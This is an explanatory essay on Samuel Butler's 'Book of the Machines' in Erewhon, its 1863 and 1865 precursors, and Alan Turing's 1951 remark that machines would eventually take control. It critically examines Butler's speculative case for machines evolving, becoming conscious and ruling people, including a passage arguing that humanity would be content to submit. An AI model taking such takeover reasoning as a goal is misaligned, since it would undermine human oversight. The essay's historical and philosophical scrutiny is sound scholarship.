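# Samuel Butler's Book of the Machines and Turing's picture of machine takeover

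## What did Turing say about Erewhon, and what kind of book is it?

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s. After the Second World War he became one of the first people to argue in public that machines could think. He ended a talk of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, by predicting that machines would one day take control, and he pointed to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) for an account of how this would happen. The novel contains a treatise called the Book of the Machines, whose fictional author argues that people are producing their own successors by constantly improving their machines.

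Turing gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The regular panellists included the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Michael Polanyi and Peter Hilton, a younger mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Archivists at King's College, Cambridge, which holds the typescripts, date *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* only to "c. 1951". Turing's mother, Sara, first published the text in a memoir. In *The Alan Turing Bibliography*, his biographer Andrew Hodges lists several later printings, the earliest from 1999.

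In the last paragraph Turing asks his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines are possible and to consider the consequences of building them. He expects strong religious opposition, unless people have become much more tolerant since Galileo's time. He also expects opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Turing thinks they are probably wrong to fear this, because they will have plenty to do trying to understand the machines and keep up with them. Once machine thinking starts, it will probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since the machines will not die and can sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concludes, "we should have to expect the machines to take control ...", but he does not explain what that way is.

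The reference is slightly odd because no machine takes control in *Erewhon*. The Erewhonians destroyed their machines centuries before the story starts. The Book of the Machines only forecasts a takeover, so Turing must have meant that forecast.

Turing names the novel, not *Darwin Among the Machines*, the 1863 newspaper letter from which Butler's treatise grew. His other reference to Butler is also to the novel. In the bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper in which he proposed his test for machine thinking, Turing (1950) lists *Erewhon*, chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines". He dates it 1865, seven years too early, and leaves out the letter. The letter does not seem to come up in his other writings on machine intelligence either. He could easily have known of it, since the chapter numbers he gives match the revised edition of 1901, and Butler names the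 letter in that edition's preface. It was also reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of his New Zealand journalism. But there is no sign that Turing read the letter, and it is better evidence about Butler than about Turing.

### Butler before *Erewhon*

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a clergyman's son from Nottinghamshire. He took a first in classics at Cambridge, declined to enter the Church, and persuaded his father to pay for him to emigrate. He landed in New Zealand in January 1860. Robinson (1990), in the *Dictionary of New Zealand Biography* entry *Butler, Samuel*, describes him as a surprisingly capable pioneer. Butler searched the headwaters of four rivers for unclaimed sheep country, discovered a pass through the mountains in February 1861, and built up a sheep station, Mesopotamia, that eventually covered about 55,000 acres and employed seven men.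 In four years he doubled his capital to £8,000. The mountain crossing in *Erewhon* comes from his expeditions.

He also wrote for the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 1 December 1863 he represented the paper on the first train from Christchurch to Ferrymead, riding on the footplate with the crew. His letter about machines, which discussed the future of the steam engine, had appeared almost six months earlier, before the settlement's railway opened.

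Butler left New Zealand in June 1864, settled in London for good and trained as a painter. He showed pictures at the Royal Academy from 1869. *Erewhon* made his name as a writer, and Robinson ranks it with *Gulliver's Travels* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* among ironic dystopias in English.

Butler's interest in machines began with Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. Butler read it in New Zealand and was, by his own account, fascinated, though he told Darwin in 1865 that he knew nothing of natural history. In December 1862 he published a dialogue in the *Press* in which one speaker explains the theory to a reluctant friend. A copy reached Darwin, who sent it to the editor of an English magazine in the hope of a reprint and praised it for giving "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. Epsilon's *Samuel Butler (1835–1902)*, a short scholarly biography, dates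 Butler's turn against Darwinism to the 1870s. When he wrote the letter of 1863, he still admired Darwin and understood the theory.

### Natural and artificial selection

Everything Butler wrote about machines relies on Darwin's idea of natural selection, which his own dialogue explains well. Animals and plants produce more young than can survive. Five hundred ewes soon become 5,000 if conditions are good, and the cats that settlers brought to New Zealand multiplied as long as there were quail to eat. Once the quail run short, the weaker, slower and less cunning cats starve. The survivors' kittens resemble their parents but vary a little, and some of these variations pass to the next generation. A variation that helps cats survive therefore becomes more common, and over a very long time such small changes add up to new species. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences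 in which individuals survive to breed, but nobody has to intend the result.

In artificial selection, variation and inheritance work as they do in natural selection, but a person, such as a farmer, decides which animals breed. Butler knew this from daily work, and in the dialogue he compares the two, saying that famine improves the cats just as careful culling improves a flock of sheep. The farmer chooses for a reason, such as better wool, but he can change the breed one round at a time without picturing what it will look like after a thousand more. In 1863 Butler applied this kind of reasoning to machines, which get made again if they are useful to people.

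### From the letter to the novel

Butler published on machines several times over nearly forty years.

| Date | Text | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1863 | "Darwin among the Machines", a letter signed "Cellarius" | The *Press*, Christchurch |
| 1 July 1865 | "The Mechanical Creation", a longer version of the letter | The *Reasoner*, London |
| 1865 | "Lucubratio Ebria", on machines as extra limbs | The *Press*, Christchurch |
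| March 1872 | *Erewhon*, with the Book of the Machines | London |
| 1901 | *Erewhon*, revised edition | London |

In the letter, Butler presents machines as a new kingdom of life that will one day rule over people, and he demands that the machines be destroyed immediately. The letter is an early example of writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, and Taylor and Dorin's history of such writing begins its account of the late nineteenth century with it. Butler rewrote the letter first as "The Mechanical Creation" and then as the Book of the Machines.

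"Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken meditation") instead describes machines as additions to the human body, so that a spade is a longer arm, and not as a rival kingdom to be feared. Writing in 1901 without a copy to hand, Butler remembered this second article as following shortly after the first, but it appeared two years later. He reused its idea in *Erewhon* as the one serious reply to the Book of the Machines. He had therefore argued both sides of the Erewhonian debate in his own journalism before he gave them to two fictional opponents.

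By 1870 Butler had four separate pieces that would become the novel: the one on machines, a fantasy about the world of the unborn, a satire on banks that resemble churches, and the trial of a man for having consumption. A friend suggested that he string them together, and he did so on Sundays over some months. Chapman & Hall turned the book down in 1871 because their reader thought it a philosophical work with little popular appeal. Trübner then published it, and the first edition sold out in about three weeks.

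For the 1901 edition Butler added about sixty pages, mainly to extend the copyright, though he admitted he would rather have cut forty or fifty. He wrote that he was still fairly satisfied with the parts he had rewritten repeatedly, of which the chapters on machines are the clearest example. He also wrote that there is "no central idea underlying 'Erewhon'". That is a reason not to use the novel's overall message to interpret the Book of the Machines, which started as a separate piece and still reads like one.

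### The frame and its four voices

The narrator of *Erewhon* is a young Englishman who works on a sheep station in an unnamed colony. He crosses the mountains to look for new land and finds an unknown country, whose name is an anagram of "nowhere". Its customs reverse Victorian ones. The courts punish illness, for example, while embezzlers receive sympathy and treatment. The country has also banned recent machinery, and the narrator's watch causes alarm.

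He learns why when he visits the Colleges of Unreason, the country's university. An antiquary there tells him that some five hundred years earlier a learned professor wrote a treatise against machines and convinced the nation. Civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" reportedly killed half the population. The victorious anti-machinists wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every book on mechanics. By the time of the narrator's visit, nobody cares any more. Scholars collect fragments of old engines the way English antiquarians collect flint arrowheads, with no thought of using them. The antiquary gives the narrator a reprint of the treatise, and chapters 23 to 25 are mostly the narrator's English version of it.

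The narrator admits that his translation is very imperfect. He does not know the technical terms, and he substitutes English names and ideas where he cannot translate the originals. He skips several pages because he finds them obscure. He also leaves out a classification of machines into genera and species, which he says was far longer than everything he translated, and he later has to abandon the original while escaping from the country. This is a good joke about scholarship, and it also lets Butler drop a line of argument whenever it suits him. The reader gets only extracts, with gaps in some of the places where a critic would most want to question the argument.

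At least four voices speak in these chapters, and it is easy to credit one of them with the words of another:

- Butler himself, who speaks in his own name only in the prefaces.
- The narrator, who translates, abridges and comments. In a footnote he mentions a plan to collect stories about the tricks and moods of engines, "not as believing in the Erewhonian Professor's theory" but because the subject interests him.
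- The treatise author, the unnamed professor, who wants the machines destroyed.
- The people the treatise author quotes in order to answer them. Some of them say that machines will always be servants, others that machines cannot reproduce or have no will of their own, and others that a life under the rule of machines would be perfectly pleasant.

Butler satirizes the narrator too, so the narrator's disbelief does not settle what Butler thought of the treatise. The narrator believes he has discovered the lost tribes of Israel. He closes the book by inviting readers to buy shares in a company that will ship the Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland and convert them to Christianity, at a profit. Nobody takes this for Butler's own proposal. The narrator also has a low opinion of the Erewhonians, and calls them "quick to offer up common sense at the shrine of logic".

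It is harder to separate the professor who wrote the treatise from the people he quotes. Near the end, he presents a calm and rather persuasive case for giving in: the machines will look after people as people look after horses and dogs, the change will be too slow to hurt anyone, and most of mankind will accept it in return for cheaper food and clothing. The case runs for three paragraphs, and apart from an opening "they say", little marks it as someone else's view, so a reader who starts in the middle will naturally take it for the professor's own. He then declares that he has "nothing in common" with people who can argue like this. In the letter of 1863, Cellarius had used the comparison with horses and dogs in his own prediction. Nine years later, Butler gave it to the people the professor opposes.

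## How do machines evolve in Butler's 1863 letter?

"Darwin among the Machines" is about 1,500 words long, and most of it describes the future. Butler explains how machines evolve in a single clause, in the middle of a list of tasks he says he knows too little to attempt. Everything else in the letter depends on that clause, so the argument is easier to judge after reading through the whole letter.

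### From the lever to man's successor

Butler congratulates his generation on its machines but says he wants to humble its pride. He starts with the simplest devices (the lever, the wedge, the inclined plane, the screw and the pulley) and suggests that all machinery descends from the lever. His example of advanced machinery is the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that was by far the largest ship in the world. Machines have developed very fast, while plants and animals have changed slowly, and Butler asks where this development will end.

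Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of nature. In his account, the vegetable kingdom developed out of the mineral, the animal kingdom followed the vegetable, and the mechanical kingdom comes next. This last kingdom is so young that people have seen only its "antediluvian prototypes". Butler does not defend this classification. He says he chose phrases such as "mechanical life" on purpose, and he waited until *Erewhon* to address whether a machine could really be alive.

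Butler offers some evidence that machines have ancestors. Darwin had pointed to rudimentary organs, such as the teeth of unborn whales, as leftovers from ancestors that used them, and Butler thinks a few machines have such organs too. In a footnote, a friend who has read the manuscript asks for an example, and Butler shows him the little lump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat foot there so that smokers could rest the bowl on a table without marking the wood. Over time the foot shrank until it had no use. Nobody designing a pipe from scratch would add the lump, so its presence suggests that each maker copied older pipes. Butler admits that the example is imperfect, but it is the best evidence in the letter that machines inherit anything.

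Butler uses the watch as an example of progress through shrinking. Some early vertebrates were far bigger than their living relatives, and the watch similarly developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. A type of machine dies out when people stop making it. Butler says clocks might die out, like the ancient saurians, if everybody came to use watches.

Butler then asks what creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, a question he has often heard people debate. He answers that people are building it. Every day they give machines more power and more of a "self-regulating, self-acting" ability, which will do for machines what intellect has done for mankind. "In the course of ages" people will find that they are the inferior race. Butler praises the successors at length, partly in phrases from *Hamlet*. He lists almost entirely faults and sorrows that they will not have, such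 as envy, greed, ambition and a guilty conscience. He never mentions anything they will try to achieve or any order they will give. Their supremacy consists of being superior and having people to feed and mend them.

Butler expects that man will then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will be better off than in his "present wild state". He reasons that people treat their animals well, on the whole, because they depend on them. Machines will likewise depend on people to build, fuel and repair them, and they cannot eat people as people eat sheep. To illustrate this dependence, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man dies while all foreign trade stops. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he thinks machines would be at least as badly off if mankind disappeared.

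Butler expects machines to treat people well mainly because the machines need human help to reproduce. This is less reassuring than he makes it sound. He concedes in the same paragraph that machines may eventually reproduce without that help, since people would like nothing better than to bring this about, but he does not say what would happen then.

### The closing trap

Butler tells his readers that they would probably be happier under the machines, then abruptly ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He argues that machines gain ground every day, because more men spend their lives tending or improving them, and that their supremacy is only a matter of time. He does not explain why his readers should fight to prevent this.

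Butler wants people to start destroying all machinery at once, and he anticipates one objection, that this is impossible as human affairs now stand. He replies that the objection proves his point. If people can no longer destroy the race of machines they have raised, their servitude has already begun.

Butler's trap is clever, but it works only on people who accept that the machines are a threat. Someone else could reply that mankind is able to destroy its machines but has no reason to. He would have admitted nothing, and Butler would still have to persuade him that the machines are on course to rule.

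The step from "we cannot give them up" to "we are their slaves" is also too quick. People could not give up wheat without mass starvation, yet wheat does not govern anyone. By Butler's own account, machines need people at least as much as people need machines, so the same test would make the machines slaves too. Anyone who makes the objection concedes only that people depend on machines and can no longer give them up without ruin. That dependence is still serious, because a society can lose the ability to give up its machines while every one of them works exactly as its owner wishes, and it may discover the loss only when somebody proposes giving them up.

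Butler ends the letter by offering the subject, free of charge, to the members of the Philosophical Society. Darwin's papers at Cambridge include a printed copy of the letter.

### Selection by use

The clause on which the letter depends comes just before the passage on rudimentary organs. Butler regrets that he cannot show in detail how "subservience to the use of man" has done among machines the work that natural selection has done among plants and animals. In other words, usefulness to people decides which kinds of machine are made again. He never spells the comparison out, but he had stated Darwin's theory clearly in his dialogue of 1862, and the parts line up like this:

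| What evolution needs | Living things | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Young differ slightly from their parents | Makers alter a design |
| Inheritance | Young resemble their parents | Makers copy earlier machines |
| Selection | Some individuals survive to breed and others do not | People order more of the useful kinds and stop making the rest |

Every row of the table is only a loose match. In the dialogue, Butler attributes variation to changes of climate, food and accident, and he says that many of the results fail. An engineer who wants to burn less coal deliberately tries changes that he expects to save it. Many of these fail too, but he succeeds much sooner. This would explain why machines evolved so much faster than living things, a difference that so impressed Butler. One speaker in the dialogue finds it unbelievable that six thousand years could have produced the differences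 between a camel and a pig, though six hundred million might. Engineers got from the lever to the steamship in far less time.

The comparison is even weaker for inheritance. A ship has no parents, and its designers can borrow from anywhere. The *Great Eastern* had paddle wheels, a screw propeller and sails, so its ancestry looks more like a net than a single line back to the lever. Unlike extinct reptiles, abandoned designs can also be revived from drawings.

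The American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, had run into the same difficulty three years earlier. Taylor and Dorin's chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes a passage from 1860 in which Gray explains natural selection through the improvement of boats. New rigs and rudders are the variations, people choose the best boats for each purpose, and the intermediate forms go out of use. Taylor and Dorin think this may be the first published comparison between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. But Gray was careful to write "if boats could engender". Butler's version of selection does not need this condition, because it only requires people to copy the boats that served them well.

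The selection Butler describes is closer to stockbreeding than to natural selection, though he compares it with nature. He calls it "human selection" in his footnote on the pipe. He considers it quicker than natural selection but less reliable, since man, unlike nature in the long run, may make mistakes. He thinks useless parts are rarer in machines than in animals because makers soon get rid of them.

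Some later readers thought that the human chooser ruined the analogy. Taylor and Dorin mention a 1910 theosophical newsletter whose editorial rejected evolutionary accounts of technology because technology needs conscious human selection. It does, but this weakens Butler's argument less than it seems to. The argument can still hold if people choose each machine deliberately, as long as nobody chooses the cumulative result. Sheep farmers similarly choose which animals to breed without choosing what the breed eventually becomes, which Darwin called "unconscious selection" in the *Origin*.

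### Why self-acting machines spread

Butler says that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, but he doesn't say why. Selection by use is one possible reason. A machine that needs less watching saves its owner wages and some accidents, so he will choose it over an otherwise equal machine. Steam engines already had the governor, a pair of spinning weights that partly closes the steam valve when the engine runs too fast, so that no one has to stand at the valve. An owner pays for a governor because he wants steady speed, without any interest in the future of the mechanical kingdom.

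The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Butler. Suppose that 1% of the engines in a country are self-acting and the other 99% need an attendant at the valve. The odds of the self-acting type are then 1 to 99. Suppose also that owners replace their engines in rounds, and that their mild preference for the self-acting type multiplies its odds by 1.1 each time. After *n* rounds:

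odds = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

share = odds / (1 + odds)

After one round the share has gone from 1% to 1.1%, a change nobody would notice. It is about 2.6% after ten rounds and just under 10% after 25. Multiplying the odds by 1.1 fifty times takes them from 1 to 99 to about 117 to 99, so after 50 rounds the share is about 54%. After 100 rounds it is above 99%. The owners produced this result without intending it, each by comparing two engines and buying the handier one.

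The strength of the preference mostly affects how long this takes. If the preference multiplies the odds by 1.5 each round, the self-acting type becomes the majority in 12 rounds, while a multiplier of only 1.01 takes about 460. The self-acting type's share grows in every case, as long as the preference lasts.

The arithmetic leaves out much of what Butler's argument needs. It assumes that a self-acting engine is already on sale, but buyers' preferences can only spread designs that exist. For machines to become more and more self-acting, engineers must keep producing new types that need even less attention, and each new type must spread slowly from rarity in the same way. Buyers' preference for these engines might also fade, for example if they turned out to be harder to mend. Above all, the arithmetic covers which engines people own, not how machines could gain power over people, and an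 engine with a governor controls only a valve. Butler moves from self-regulation to supremacy over the earth in two sentences, and the only link he gives between them is "the course of ages".

Butler's complaint that more and more men are tending machines is also in some tension with this process, because self-acting machines should need fewer attendants. Both can be true if the number of machines grows faster than the labour per machine falls. That is plausible for the 1860s, but Butler gives no figures.

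### The two articles of 1865

After returning to London, Butler wrote about machines twice more before he began to put *Erewhon* together. One of these pieces, "The Mechanical Creation", appeared in the *Reasoner*, a paper published by the secularist George Jacob Holyoake. It developed the same argument as the letter and the novel, and by Butler's account it was longer than the letter and shorter than the version in the novel.

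"Lucubratio Ebria" contradicts that argument. Its narrator claims to be writing late at night under the influence of hot whisky and water, and warns that readers may find it nothing but a drunken dream. But Butler wrote in a covering letter that he had weighed almost every sentence, and had done it "upon tea, not upon whiskey".

The article starts from a difference that the 1863 letter had passed over, between limbs that evolved and limbs that were planned. Butler says that chance and change shaped animals' limbs over millions of years, without the animals' knowledge or control. Then one ape picked up a stick. Its descendants used the stick to help them walk upright and to beat their younger brothers, and in time found that it was a lever. Man had learned to add limbs to his body by forethought, and so became a "vertebrate machinate mammal". The letter also begins with the lever, but treats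 it as the ancestor of a rival race rather than as an extension of the human arm.

Butler concludes that "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, was wrong to treat machines as animals and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He sees them instead as limbs and organs that people add to their bodies. He describes a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once and an umbrella as an organ for wet weather, and says that a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book". Because money buys limbs, he argues, the rich and the poor now differ in bodily organisation more than any two races do. He compares the respect people show the rich to a dog's reverence for man. He admits that this comparison is open to question, but stands by his claim that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen.

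In the letter, people select machines. Natural selection also appears in "Lucubratio Ebria", but there it preserves the new limbs as parts of human society, and they pass with modifications from one generation to the next. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) add that machines on this view also change the surroundings in which people grow up and evolve. Butler writes, "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship".

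People keep useful devices, copy them and improve them, and later generations start from the improved versions. This selection by use fits equally well with the account of machines as a race of their own and the account of them as part of the human body, so it cannot settle which is right. Butler would need a separate argument for that, for instance that machines could come to have interests different from those of their owners.

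Butler put forward the two views within months of each other, and the dates don't show that he abandoned either one. In "Lucubratio Ebria" he told readers in Christchurch that it was a mistake to expect machines to triumph over mankind. In "The Mechanical Creation" he enlarged, for readers in London, the letter that had predicted this. "Lucubratio Ebria" came out four weeks later than "The Mechanical Creation", but it had to reach New Zealand by sea, and *Babbage Meets Darwin*, following the historian Bruce Mazlish, places its writing first.

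## Why does the Book of the Machines hold that machines could come alive?

In his letter of 1863 Butler called machines a new kingdom of life without arguing that they were alive. The treatise author does argue that they could come alive, mostly by answering people who say that machines lack something every higher living thing has, such as consciousness or a way to reproduce. But he says he fears no existing machines, because they are to future machines what the early reptiles were to man.

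The writer's claim is therefore about the future, and he could make it in a weak form (machines could come alive) or a strong one (they probably will, if people carry on as they are). The weak form is enough to answer someone who thinks machine life is impossible, but it isn't much of a reason to destroy a country's machinery, as he wants to do. He asks whether it would not be "safer to nip the mischief in the bud", but that depends on how likely the mischief is and how much people would lose by destroying the machines.

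### Consciousness

The treatise opens in chapter 23 (online as NZETC's *The Book of the Machines*) by describing the earth as a hot ball with a slowly cooling crust. An observer who knew no physical science would have said that nothing conscious could come out of it. Because consciousness did appear, the treatise's author thinks it may appear again in a new form, even if nobody can see signs of it yet.

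Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that this denies the uniformity of nature, the assumption that the same natural laws hold at all times. That seems wrong, because the observer errs out of ignorance, and the laws could have been the same throughout. The example is a fair warning that people are bad at judging what matter cannot do, but it shows little else. It is a single case, and anyone citing it had to live on a planet where consciousness arose. It doesn't show how often this happens, or give a reason to expect it of machines rather than of other things, such as clouds.

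The treatise author picks machines because they change so fast. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, points to the advances machines have made in the last thousand, and asks what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million. But these advances are in things like strength and accuracy, and he gives no reason to think consciousness grows along with them. He also says that machines have "little consciousness now", which implies that they already have some.

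He then defends that assumption by asking who can draw a line between conscious and unconscious things, or any line at all. A hen's eggshell is a device for holding an egg, just as an egg-cup is for holding the shell. Holbo (2018), in *Panpsychism, Erewhon Edition*, reads this part of the treatise as in effect an argument for panpsychism, the view that all matter has an element of consciousness. Danta (2021), in *Panpsychism and speculative evolutionary aesthetics*, also thinks Butler uses panpsychism to speculate about conscious machines. One of Holbo's commenters, Murali, replied that "You can't just Sorites your way" to such a view. In the sorites, an ancient puzzle, nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain is still not a heap. In the same way, consciousness could fade out gradually somewhere below the mollusc and be absent from a steam engine. The eggshell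 example does support the narrower claim that growing in a hen rather than being made by a potter doesn't show whether a thing could be conscious.

The treatise author next looks for low forms of consciousness in plants. One kind of plant closes its petals on a fly and digests it, but ignores a drop of rain or a stick. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. He credits the potato with "a certain low cunning" and asks what consciousness is, if not this. He suggests that people think potatoes have no feelings because potatoes make no noise when boiled.

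An obvious objection is that the potato's growth is only chemistry. Botanists now know that a hormone collects on the shaded side of a shoot and makes the cells there grow longer, which bends the shoot towards the light. The Book of the Machines replies that human sensation may be chemical and mechanical too. It would rather ask what kind of levers a man is made of than what his temperament is, and it looks forward to the day when a microscope can show from a single hair whether its owner will put up with an insult.

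This is a good but limited reply. If a chemical explanation ruled out consciousness in potatoes, it would rule it out in people too. But some chemical arrangements may feel while others do not, and a brain differs from a potato in many ways. Atmore reads the potato example as a reductio ad absurdum, meant to show that purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of conscious purpose. He adds that the philosopher Daniel Dennett would happily describe the potato as solving the problem of getting light, without supposing that it is a problem for the potato. If that is right, purposeful behaviour in an engine would not be evidence of consciousness either.

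The potato is also an awkward model for a machine because it acts for its own benefit, while a steam engine does not go looking for coal. Glen Tomkins, another commenter on Holbo's post, makes this point about a watch, which gains nothing from telling the time. F. Foundling answers that good timekeeping does benefit the watch's design, since people go on making watches of that design. This is selection by use again. It gives machines something like interests, but these belong to the design, and nothing has to feel them.

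### The dilemma

The Book of the Machines offers two possibilities. Perhaps many actions that people call mechanical involve more consciousness than they have allowed, in which case the higher machines already have the germs of it. Or perhaps plants and crystals have no consciousness, in which case conscious people evolved from ancestors that had none. It would then not be improbable in principle for conscious machines to descend from unconscious ones.

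This is the best argument in the chapter, and it does not depend on the potato example or on panpsychism. Panpsychism is at most the first half of the argument, so a reader who finds it absurd can accept the second half and still has to admit that conscious machines are possible.

Neither half of the argument makes conscious machines likely, though. If all mechanical action contains germs of consciousness, a landslide has them too, and the treatise author still has to explain why an engine's germs would grow. If consciousness came from unconscious ancestors, it came through nerves and brains, which does not make a route through pistons probable. His claim is also very hard to check. He says the new phase of mind would be so foreign to people that trying to define it would be absurd, so it is hard to see how anybody would know when machines had reached it.

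The treatise author expected machines to hear for themselves one day. In his time, when one locomotive whistled in alarm and another drew back, the second driver had to hear the warning. Machines now exchange signals constantly with no human ear in between. Atmore calls Butler prescient about this and asks how such machines would differ significantly from their makers. One possible difference is that a machine can respond to a signal without feeling anything, so the fulfilled prediction doesn't settle whether machines could come alive.

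### Reproduction

The second half of the dilemma comes with an exception, because people became conscious through a long line of descent and machines do not seem to have a reproductive system. The treatise author addresses this in chapter 24, online as Standard Ebooks' *The Machines*. He grants that nobody will see a fertile union between two vapour-engines (the treatise's name for steam engines), "with the young ones playing about the door of the shed". But plants and animals reproduce in very different ways, and a new class of life may have its own way. He says that a reproductive system is only a system for reproduction, and that nearly every machine has been systematically produced by other machines.

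The Book of the Machines argues that people may be part of the reproductive system of machines, just as the humble bee (a bumblebee) is part of red clover's. Clover cannot reproduce unless the bee fertilises it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. This is the book's reply to critics who object that it is people who make machines reproduce.

Butler probably took the clover from Darwin. According to the text of the *Origin* at Darwin Online, which marks the changes between editions, Darwin wrote in 1859 that only humble-bees visit common red clover, because other bees cannot reach the nectar. By 1861 he had added an experiment, also at Darwin Online, in which a hundred heads of red clover produced 2,700 seeds and a hundred that he had protected from bees produced none.

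Philosophers of biology have since had to decide how much outside help a thing can have and still count as reproducing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes Peter Godfrey-Smith's category of "scaffolded" reproducers, which something else reproduces. Viruses are scaffolded reproducers, and they still evolve. James Griesemer's definition is stricter and requires some material to pass from parent to offspring. Machines would fail that test, because a lathe that cuts a piston leaves no part of itself in the engine. Godfrey-Smith considers the requirement too narrow.

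On the broader view, needing help does not disqualify machines. The comparison with clover is weak, though, because a bee does much less for clover than people do for machines. The bee moves pollen, but the plan for a new clover plant is inside the seed. The plan for a steam engine is in drawings and in engineers' heads, and people also gather the materials and decide whether to build it. Unlike bees, people can also be persuaded to refuse, and the treatise author is urging them to.

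In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could carry its own plan. *From Idea to Reality* describes his design, in which a tape holds a coded description of the machine. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and makes a new machine, a copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control unit coordinates the two. Because the machine copies the tape separately, the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on for ever. By this standard, a vapour-engine does not reproduce itself; people make it with the help of other machines.

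The next objection is that machines do not produce their own kind. Machinery makes thimbles, for example, but a thimble cannot make another thimble. The Book of the Machines answers that a butterfly does not produce a butterfly either, but lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. This answer is weak because the egg eventually becomes another butterfly, while a thimble has no offspring at all.

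He had a better answer available. An animal's parent both makes it and serves as its model, whereas a thimble is made by a press and modelled on last year's thimbles. For selection to work, new thimbles must resemble earlier thimbles, but they needn't resemble the press. Even a faint resemblance is enough, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Small parents of size 0.75 have three offspring each, averaging 0.85 in size, and large parents of size 1 have four, averaging 0.9. The two groups of offspring differ much less in size than their parents did, but if the two kinds of parent are equally common, the average size still rises in one generation from 0.875 to about 0.879.

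The treatise author gives up the idea that a machine must have a single parent. He suggests that a few kinds of machine might breed for all the rest, just as most ants and bees never breed. He thinks people go wrong by treating a complicated machine as one thing, when "in truth it is a city or society". In his account, each part of a vapour-engine has its own special breeders and another department assembles the parts, which is a fair description of an engineering works. He concedes that machines have only the germ of a true reproductive system and that the parallel with living things will probably never be complete.

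Taylor and Dorin's *Rise of the Self-Replicators* traces the idea of reproducing machines back to Bernard de Fontenelle and the clergyman William Paley. In 1683, Fontenelle argued against treating animals as machines because two watches side by side never produce a third. In 1802, Paley imagined a watch that made watches and insisted that it would still need a designer. Butler added evolution to the idea, and in *Erewhon* he described a whole society of different machines doing the reproducing, about 75 years before von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines.

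The Book of the Machines uses feeding to illustrate how fast machines might develop a reproductive system. A spade runs on the bread and meat its user has eaten, and a plough on the horse's oats, so both tools rely on another creature's stomach. The vapour-engine burns its own fuel, and the treatise treats this as having a stomach of its own. It suggests that machines, having acquired a stomach so recently, might make an equal stride towards true reproduction. The comparison is a good one, though the engine still depends on a person to feed it, and the treatise itself describes the stoker as its cook.

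He also gives a reason to expect the stride. People spend enormous labour on making machines "breed always better and better" because they believe it is in their interest. This incentive lets him argue that the change is likely as well as possible, and machines have taken over more and more of the work of making machines. But buyers want cheap engines, and a factory full of specialised tools can supply them without any self-copying engines. The incentive therefore makes better factories likely, but it is much weaker evidence that machines will ever reproduce without people.

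### The engine driver

Chapter 25 considers the objection that a vapour-engine may have strength but has no will of its own. The treatise author replies that people have none either, because a man is "the resultant and exponent" of all the forces that have acted on him, before his birth and since. He seems free only because nobody knows all these forces, and his boldest thought is as inevitable as the fall of a dead leaf in the wind. Atmore connects this with the French physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature could calculate the entire future.

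The Book of the Machines gives the example of a train driver. The engine has to run once it has steam up. Although the driver seems free to stop it whenever he pleases, he chooses to stop only where other people have fixed a stop or when something blocks the line. His employers know roughly how much food and warmth will keep him at work, just as they know how much coal and water the engine needs. If he stops the train on a whim, they have misjudged him, much as they might have missed a flaw in the boiler.

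Quantum mechanics has made Laplace's kind of certainty doubtful, but this does not much help the objector, since a driver who stopped at random would have no more will than one who had to stop.

A stronger objection draws on compatibilism, the view of many philosophers that people can act freely even if everything they do has a cause. On this view the driver has a will because he wants his wages, understands the signal and acts accordingly. The engine does none of these things, whether or not they have causes. The treatise author admits a version of this difference when he says the man is conscious of his wants and the engine does not seem to be. He calls the difference temporary, citing his earlier argument about consciousness. His reply about will therefore depends on that argument, which established only a possibility.

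The argument also works by bringing people down to the level of machines. If the driver is as determined as the engine, then so is a falling stone, and nobody takes that as a sign that stones are alive. The Book of the Machines rightly concludes only that the regular action of machines is "no proof of the absence of vitality", which removes an objection to machine life but adds nothing in its favour.

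Atmore also finds a contradiction between chapter 24, where neglected machines "turn churlish and refuse to work at all" as if they could choose, and chapter 25, where nobody chooses anything. The churlishness may just be a lively way to describe a breakdown. A worse problem is that the treatise author asks whether there is any spontaneity in the people "who drive the driver" by deciding where the trains stop, but the narrator skips the answer.

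### Emergencies

The treatise author himself raises the last objection, that animals cope with the unexpected better than machines do. A machine is superhumanly strong and accurate at its own job, but it "shows badly in a dilemma", and when disturbed it may go from bad to worse like a lunatic.

He replies that machines are still in their infancy. Taken alone, this begs the question, because calling something an infant assumes that it will grow up. He also says that an oyster can handle only the emergencies it is likely to face, and that people have plenty of accidents because they fail to adapt. That is true, though a person can handle far more emergencies than an oyster can.

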